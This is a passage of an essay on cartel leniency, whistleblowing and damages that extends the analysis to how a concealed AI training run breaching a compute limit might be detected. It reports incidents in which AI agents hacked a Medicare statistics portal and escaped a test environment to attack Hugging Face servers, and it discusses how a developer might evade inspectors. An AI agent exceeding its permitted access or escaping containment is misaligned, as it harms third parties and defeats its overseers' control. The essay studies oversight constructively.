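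Investigations seem to prompt confessions mainly when immunity is still available. Van Damme and Zhou (2016) studied the timing of leniency applications by members of cartels that the European Commission prosecuted between 1996 and 2014. The start of an investigation did not change the rate of applications in the market under investigation, but it raised the rate in other markets where a firm under investigation was also colluding. One explanation is that immunity has often already been claimed in the original market but is still available in the others. In 2006, British Airways was under investigation in one market and could still have claimed immunity in another, but Virgin applied first.

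The people who decide whether a firm confesses weigh their own interests as well as the firm's. A guilty chief executive has his job to protect, and a director who took no part in the cartel may be sued for staying silent. In Japan, shareholders of Sumitomo Electric sued its directors for failing to seek leniency. The threat of such a suit gives directors a personal reason to confess, but only if they expect shareholders to find out about the cartel.

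The calculation also leaves out conscience. Some directors would report a crime even if staying silent would cost less, while others think it is wrong to inform on business colleagues.

The evidence may also be too weak for immunity. If the application has a one in four chance of failing and the firm then pays the full €140 million, confessing costs €57.5 million on average, which is more than staying silent costs at a monthly risk of 1 per cent. The example probably overstates this danger, because an authority with too little evidence to grant immunity may also have too little to impose a fine.

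### Thirty-four interviews in the Netherlands

Jaspers, a criminologist in Rotterdam, asked people who had faced this choice why they confessed or kept quiet. The 34 interviewees were 17 competition lawyers, 6 in-house lawyers and 11 chief executives and directors who had considered leniency for their own companies. The executives' cartels were in construction, heavy industry, services and finance. These cartels had three to seven members, typically met twice a year and lasted 3.4 years on average.

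Seven of the 11 executives decided against leniency and four pursued it. Six of the 11 cases led to a fine, so at least one of the silent companies, and possibly as many as five, escaped one. The sample is too small to show how often silence works, and the executives were found largely through lawyers and professional contacts, so they may not be typical.

The experienced lawyers described leniency applications as the exception. Firms that did apply usually felt they had no choice or saw an advantage in it. A merger could prompt an application because the companies' internal investigations might turn up old offences. One lawyer spoke of getting rid of "skeletons in the closet" before selling a company. New managers who wanted a fresh start also applied. These applications often concerned cartels that had already ended.

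Two of the four executives who pursued leniency wanted to change how their companies did business. The other two used leniency against fellow cartel members after the cartel had ended or the firms had stopped keeping to the agreement. Jaspers also describes two companies that wanted to escape a dominant firm that supplied and competed with them. One executive said this firm gave him a price list every year and made it increasingly hard for his company to do business. He saw his application partly as a way to cause the firm serious trouble.

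Economists have suggested more elaborate schemes, in which a firm joins a cartel planning to betray it later, or confesses to a small cartel to distract the authority from a larger one. Jaspers described these schemes to the interviewees and found no support for either in the Netherlands. This is some evidence that they are rare, though a firm that had tried one would have good reason to hide it.

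One company came close to confessing but lacked proof. Its in-house lawyer said an internal investigation had found illegal regional agreements with competitors and mapped them in detail. The lawyers discussed the agreements with the head of the legal department in Germany and drafted a leniency application, but abandoned it because they had too little written evidence, "nothing but suspicions really". The company could probably have met the CMA's test for a marker, but a completed application requires more evidence. The lack of documents also made silence safer, because an authority would have found the agreements harder to prove.

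Other companies feared their competitors' reaction. In markets where rivals often work together legally, a firm that confesses may lose partners it needs. The in-house lawyer of a medium-sized company said a firm that applies for leniency "will be treated like dirt by the others in the market". Some clients objected on principle to betraying people they regarded as colleagues, even when their lawyer thought leniency was their best option.

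The cost of applying also discouraged firms. An application takes a lot of lawyers' and executives' time, which the company pays for immediately, whereas a fine is uncertain and may be years away. A multinational also has to deal with several authorities at once. WilmerHale (2018) warned that making key employees available for interviews around the world can seriously disrupt a business.

Small firms had another reason to stay silent. Their owners had often taken part in the cartel, so applying for leniency meant confessing to their own offence. The head of a multinational could treat the same conduct as a local problem at a subsidiary. This fits the statistical finding that large and listed companies are more likely to confess.

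Between 30 and 40 per cent of the people Jaspers approached declined to take part. Most of the former cartel companies that declined were multinationals, so small and local firms are probably overrepresented. The lawyers who took part mostly worked for law firms with large international clients, which partly makes up for this.

Interviewees also described firms that, once committed to applying, exaggerated the facts to make sure they qualified. Interviewees had seen applications in the same case contradict each other. Pressure to confess quickly and convincingly may therefore produce more confessions but less reliable ones.

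### Damages claims

The interviewees frequently mentioned follow-on damages, which immunity doesn't cover. These had made one lawyer slower to recommend leniency, which he or she compared to an operation that succeeds but kills the patient. Interviewees said damages could reach four or five times the authority's fine. The Netherlands is a popular place to bring such claims, and specialised companies finance them in return for a share of the proceeds. In one case a Dutch court ordered the engineering company ABB to pay €68 million to TenneT, which runs the Dutch electricity grid.

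Higher damages make silence more attractive, even though a silent firm that gets caught must also pay them, because a firm that confesses is certain to face claims and one that stays silent may never face them. Suppose damages in the earlier example are €440 million, four times the fine, instead of €20 million. Confessing then costs €450 million and getting caught costs €560 million. The monthly risk of exposure at which confessing becomes cheaper rises from about 0.67 per cent to about 4.4 per cent.

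Lufthansa's confession seems to have been worthwhile despite the damages claims. Within two days of the air cargo raids, claimants had filed 20 class actions against it in the United States. According to figures Jaspers takes from Bergman and Sokol, it settled for $85 million and spent an average of $12 million a year on outside lawyers between 2005 and 2009. The total, about $145 million, is less than half of the €338.3 million European fine it avoided. A company facing similar claims but a smaller fine might have chosen not to confess.

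Damages could also encourage confessions if the first firm to confess paid little and the others paid in full. Jaspers cites a 2015 economic paper in which Buccirossi, Marvão and Spagnolo argue that this would strengthen leniency as long as claimants could see all the evidence. American law partly does this by letting a successful leniency applicant limit its liability to single damages, while the other cartel members face triple damages.

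Fear of these claims also changes how firms cooperate. Jaspers found that applicants mostly give testimony orally, so that less of it exists on paper. Firms also fight cases for longer, because customers could treat a settlement with the authority as an admission of guilt.

### Rules against waiting

Since 2022 the Justice Department has required companies seeking leniency to report a cartel promptly after discovering it. It is no longer enough for them to promptly end their part in it, which was the requirement at issue in the Stolt-Nielsen case.

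A firm's time to report is counted from when an "authoritative representative of the applicant for legal matters" learns of the conduct, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2022) explains. The earlier guidance named the board and the company's lawyers, but the new guidance doesn't specify who qualifies. A general counsel like O'Brien almost certainly would, but it is less clear whether a regional compliance officer would.

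A company that confirms its involvement but reports only after learning of a government investigation is no longer eligible for leniency. In announcing the change, the Justice Department warned boards, executives and their lawyers against "sitting on their hands" after detecting a crime.

In the earlier example, a board facing a monthly risk of 1 per cent waited because it thought it would have an even chance of immunity after a warning. The new rule takes away much of that chance, which makes confessing at once the cheaper choice again. But the rule may discourage a company that has already waited too long, such as one that discovered a cartel two years ago. If it can no longer get immunity, confessing may cost almost as much as being caught, so it has little reason to come forward. A new general counsel who finds that a predecessor knew about a cartel would be in a particularly awkward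 position.

It is unclear how often the department has refused leniency because a company reported late. Kumar described the programme as thriving in 2024, so the rule does not seem to have driven applicants away, although the head of an enforcement programme is unlikely to say publicly that it is failing.

Another American policy may make waiting more attractive. In 2019 the Antitrust Division began to allow deferred prosecution agreements for companies with effective compliance programmes. Under these agreements, prosecutors file charges, but the company avoids a conviction if it meets their conditions. Some critics worried that companies would keep quiet and seek an agreement only if caught. Powers replied that prosecutors also consider prompt reporting when deciding who gets an agreement, and that an agreement offers neither immunity nor lower damages. He added that requests for markers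 had remained steady, although the policy was then only seven months old.

In Britain, the CMA offers full immunity to firms that apply before an investigation has begun, while later applicants can get only a reduced penalty. A firm that waits for a raid therefore can't get full immunity, even if it is the first to confess. In its 2025 guidance, the CMA also tries to make the outcome easier to predict. Firms can seek confidential guidance before applying, and the CMA says it will favour the applicant when a decision is close. This may help companies whose evidence is uncertain, like the Dutch firm that abandoned its draft.

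### Paying employees to report first

The Antitrust Division's whistleblower rewards, normally 15 to 30 per cent of the fine, put more pressure on companies to report quickly. Krotoski and Sidhu explain in *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era* (2025) that a tip must be voluntary and original to earn a reward. Informants can first approach the department anonymously through a lawyer. Even employees who took part in the cartel can qualify, unless they coerced others or clearly led or started it.

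If the adhesives cartel led to an American fine of $10 million, the junior sales representative could receive between $1.5 million and $3 million. The programme relies on a law that lets the US Postal Service pay for information about postal offences, so the crime must have some connection with the mail, such as an invoice the conspirators posted.

The Department of Justice announced the first reward, of $1 million, on 29 January 2026, and it appears to be the only one so far. According to the department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*, the informant exposed bid rigging on a website that auctioned used cars. EBLOCK, an online auction company, bought the business in November 2020, and the bid rigging continued until February 2022. EBLOCK accepted a deferred prosecution agreement and a $3.28 million fine, so the informant received about 30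 per cent of the fine.

Morrison Foerster's *Antitrust Division Awards First $1 Million Whistleblower Payout* (2026) notes that EBLOCK had learned that a business it had acquired was involved in bid rigging. The Justice Department said that EBLOCK took no immediate action to end it. Mueller had likewise let collusion continue after buying its copper tube subsidiaries, but it still had time to report first.

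Omeed Assefi, the official who announced the reward, said that "the race is faster now" because employees have a reason to beat their companies to the department. He had described a "frenzy of people coming forward" even before the payment, according to Mondaq (2026). In September 2026 another official, Daniel Glad, urged companies to seek a marker before finishing an internal investigation, because a whistleblower's report can affect whether leniency is still available (Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026)). No figures have been published on how many tips concerned real cartels, so it is too early to say how much the rewards have achieved.

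Rewards work by raising the risk of exposure. Raising the monthly risk in the earlier example from 0.5 to 1 per cent would make confession cheaper than silence. Rewards also apply to cartels that have already ended, so a company can no longer feel safe just because it has quietly stopped colluding.

Critics object that rewards encourage employees to bypass their companies' reporting channels. Krotoski and Sidhu, who advise companies, warn that employees find a hotline less attractive when the government offers money and initial anonymity, especially if the company is slow to respond or retaliates. The Lufthansa employees who went to their compliance officers enabled the company to confess. If they had gone to the American government instead, Lufthansa might have learned of its cartel from investigators. Under the current American rules, their report could also have disqualified the company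 from the strongest form of leniency.

The reply is that many employees would not have reported internally anyway. In a 2024 survey by the accounting firm EY, which Krotoski and Sidhu cite, more than half of employees doubted that their company would deal with misconduct they reported, and nearly half feared retaliation. If an employee would never have reported internally, a reward does not deprive the company of a report. This answers only part of the objection, because some employees who trust their company may still choose a million-dollar reward over reporting internally. The survey also asked about misconduct in general, not cartels.

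Rewards can also improve internal reporting, since a company has more reason to answer employees quickly when it knows they can report elsewhere. But in November 2026 Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* reported experts' concerns that a new reward programme for fraud tips could rush internal investigations and sometimes backfire.

The Justice Department's Criminal Division, which does not handle cartels, has found a way to reduce the conflict. If an employee reports misconduct internally, the company has 120 days to report it to the division. A company that does so and meets the division's other conditions can still expect to avoid prosecution, even if the employee has already told the government. The antitrust leniency programme has no such grace period. Adding one there would be harder, because companies hurry to report for fear of losing their place to another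 cartel member.

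## Who inside an AI developer would first notice a concealed breach

Suppose an international agreement limits any AI training run to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and inspectors check what developers declare. A developer trains a model on 50,000 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. After 50 days and 0.86 × 10²⁶ operations, the developer tells the inspectors that the run has ended. But it continues for another 100 days, reaching a total of 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, while the developer's records list the chips as serving customers.

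To recognise this concealed breach, a person must know both how long the run really lasted and what the company told the inspectors, and few people need both facts for their work.

| Who | What they would see | What they might not know | Whom they could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who allocate computing power | Chips still training after the declared end | What the company declared | Managers, in-house counsel, an authority |
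| Finance | A large customer-service cost with no matching revenue | What the chips were doing | The finance chief, auditors |
| Engineers on the run | The run itself | The limit or the declaration | Managers, in-house counsel, an authority |
| Safety evaluators | A surprisingly capable model, or no model at all | How the company trained it | Managers, outside assessors, an authority |
| Security | Unusual access restrictions, and logs of the run | Why the project is secret | Managers, in-house counsel, an authority |
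| In-house counsel | The declaration | The real length of the run | The board |
| The board | Total spending and management's summary | Almost all the detail | The authority, on the company's behalf |
| Outside assessors | Whatever their access covers | Anything outside it | The company, the public, perhaps an authority |
| Cloud suppliers | Power use and data traffic typical of training | What their customer declared | Their own lawyers, an authority |
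| A buyer's lawyers | Contracts, invoices and the declaration, perhaps years later | What the technical records mean | The buyer |

### The people closest to the chips

The staff who allocate computing power would probably notice first. Other teams are always asking them for more chips, and the team that serves customers would know that it never received the 50,000 labelled as its own. But a false label wouldn't prove a breach, because the company might only be hiding a new model from competitors.

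Finance staff would see the spending. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the extra 100 days cost $240 million, which the accounts attribute to serving customers who do not exist. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists financial audits among the weaker checks because a company can forge documents, but adds that forgery is harder when employees can report it.

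The engineers on the training run know the most, and there can be many of them. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named for three prominent models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists probably leave out others who might notice a breach, such as data centre staff. However, many contributors prepare data or test the finished model and don't need to know when training stopped.

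A company planning a breach could restrict the work to a few people it trusts. Suppose each person who understands the breach has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 300 people understand it, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent if only 20 do. The real difference could be larger, because the company would choose the 20 for their loyalty.

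Automation could shrink the group further. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A company could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know that something was wrong. For now, a developer needs human researchers. In its autumn 2026 study of Anthropic, the evaluator METR found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

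Safety evaluators might wonder why a model is so much better than a training run of the declared size should produce. This is only a weak clue to a hidden run, because better methods can also produce such a model. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. The company might also keep the model from its evaluators.

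### Matching the run to the declaration

The lawyer who prepares the declaration is well placed to recognise the breach only if she checks the figure herself. If she relies on the project manager, she will unknowingly pass on his lie. The board could also miss the breach, because it sees billions of dollars of spending on chips and would hardly notice $240 million recorded in the wrong column.

An internal audit team could compare the declaration with the chip records. Such teams normally report to the board instead of senior management. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett argued in 2023 that developers of the most advanced AI need an internal audit team, partly because whistleblowers could go to it. He also warned that senior management can capture the team. An audit has a better chance of finding a breach here than in most cartel cases, because a training run on 50,000 chips leaves logs, power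 bills and very large files.

Cloud suppliers hold some of the same evidence outside the developer's control. Baker and colleagues note that measurements such as power use may distinguish training a model from running it for customers. They also suggest asking whether a company's stated activities make sense. Their example is an AI developer that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. But a supplier would need to know what its customer had declared to recognize a breach, and it may lose a very large contract if it reports one.

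A buyer's lawyers would have both the contracts and the declaration, but they would arrive late. Like the outside advisers in a merger clean room, they might also not understand the technical record they were reading.

The simplest improvement would be to show every declaration to the people who worked on the run. An engineer could then see that "50 days" was false without access to legal files.

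### An agent in the Medicare portal

An incident at OpenAI suggests how long evidence can go unread even when nobody seems to have hidden it. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

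Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team found the incident during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had recorded it internally by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency read the email the next day.

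OpenAI staff therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach, then at least 29 more to report it. It is unclear when its lawyers or directors learned of it. OpenAI said that it had wanted to give the Australian agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Unlike a firm seeking a leniency marker, OpenAI had little to gain by reporting the breach before the investigation was complete.

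The review followed another incident, in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opens the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state alleges that the company had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were getting out.

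Trouble in one place seems to have given staff a reason to look in another, as at Virgin Atlantic after the cargo raids. The hidden training run has no victim to call the company, so a search may never begin. But a run that occupies 50,000 chips for 150 days is much harder to overlook than one agent among billions of runs. The main obstacle would be persuading someone who notices it to ask questions.

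### Outside assessors

Two leading developers now let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require some redactions.

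METR's first months at Anthropic show how close such a team might get to a hidden run. Between August and October, its staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including figures on training compute. They also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Of all METR's planned work, this was the closest to a check that could expose chips recorded under a false label. Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the study. There is no sign that the company was hiding a breach. It regards compute and training information as commercially sensitive, as most developers would.

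Redactions also limit what the public can learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. An assessor who found the hidden run could probably warn the public, but might have to leave out the figures that proved it.

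OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors, each working within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent reviewing the company's own tests of its models' behaviour. Neither project involves counting chips, so either team could do its work well and still miss the hidden run.

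OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that in December Apollo Research said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm finding. Apollo could say this publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work.

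Assessors may be more useful as people to confide in than as investigators. An engineer who is uneasy about the run could mention it to an assessor who works nearby, understands the figures and doesn't report to the engineer's manager. This works only if employees believe they can talk to assessors safely.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides disagree about the reason, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

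OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak said OpenAI had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' open letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reported that the letter also expressed concern that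 communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

An outsider can't tell which account is right without knowing what the three shared. A company has to be able to discipline staff who leak secrets, and an employee may sincerely misjudge what an assessor is allowed to see. But if the engineer on the hidden run isn't sure what he may show an assessor, he will probably show nothing, because the proof of the breach consists of compute and training records, which are among the company's most sensitive information.

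### Whistleblower law in California and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report problems. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

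Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel. They must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone accused in the report. If Stolt-Nielsen had been under such a rule, O'Brien's allegations would have reached the independent directors without an anonymous letter.

These protections would not cover many of the people in the table. They apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include a safety evaluator but probably not an accountant or someone who allocates chips. An oversized training run is also not automatically a violation of the Act, though it might become one if the company made misleading public statements about catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects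 other employees who report a suspected breach of state or federal law, so it would help them if the United States had written the agreement's limit into law.

The European rules protect more people. Since 2 August 2026, the EU whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects current and former employees, contractors and people who work for suppliers, provided they reasonably believed their information was true. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A whistleblower can also go straight to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has a confidential channel.

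The European rules may also cover the hidden run better. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the limit in the example. A company that conceals a run of 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations on a model meant for the European market might break this rule as well as the agreement. But the directive leaves national rules on classified information and lawyers' professional privilege in place, so an in-house lawyer who discovered the run could face much the same difficulty as O'Brien.

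### How far the comparison with cartels holds

A breach at an AI developer may leave more witnesses than a cartel, because training a large model requires chips, electricity and engineers, while three or four managers can fix prices by telephone. This makes discovery more likely, although some witnesses, like the clerks who book a cartel's meeting rooms, may not know they are helping to break a rule.

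The order for the hidden run may also come from the company's leaders. Amcor's outside directors could act because they had no part in the cartel, but if the whole board had approved the run, no director would be uninvolved. The company would then resemble the owner-run paving firm, and only an employee, a supplier or an assessor could expose the run.

A government may also be keeping the secret. If a state wants the forbidden model, it can classify the project and treat anyone who tells foreign inspectors as a spy. The national authority that would normally receive a report might have ordered the training run itself. Cartel law is of little help here because it relies on an authority that wants to find the offence.

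*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes guaranteed asylum for whistleblowers, reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews with AI staff in neutral places. It rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. That may be true of setting them up, but it is harder to know whether an engineer with a family at home would use them. Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of both measures unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they can lie. They therefore combine these measures with intelligence gathering and technical checks on the chips, some of which still need years of development.

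There may also be no body that can offer immunity. A developer that confesses to a hidden training run might have to delete a model worth far more than its computing cost, and get nothing in return. It would then have even more reason to stay silent than the cartel members who choose not to confess.

Even if an authority did offer immunity, the developer might have no one to race to report the breach, because a company that breaks a limit on its own has no partner in the offence. One remedy would be to make cloud suppliers liable if they knowingly help to hide a training run, and to offer immunity to whichever company reports first. The supplier would then have a reason to check its power records, and the developer would have to worry about what the supplier might find. Rewards for employees who report could create similar pressure. Neither measure would do much against a state that controlled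 the developer, the supplier and the authority.
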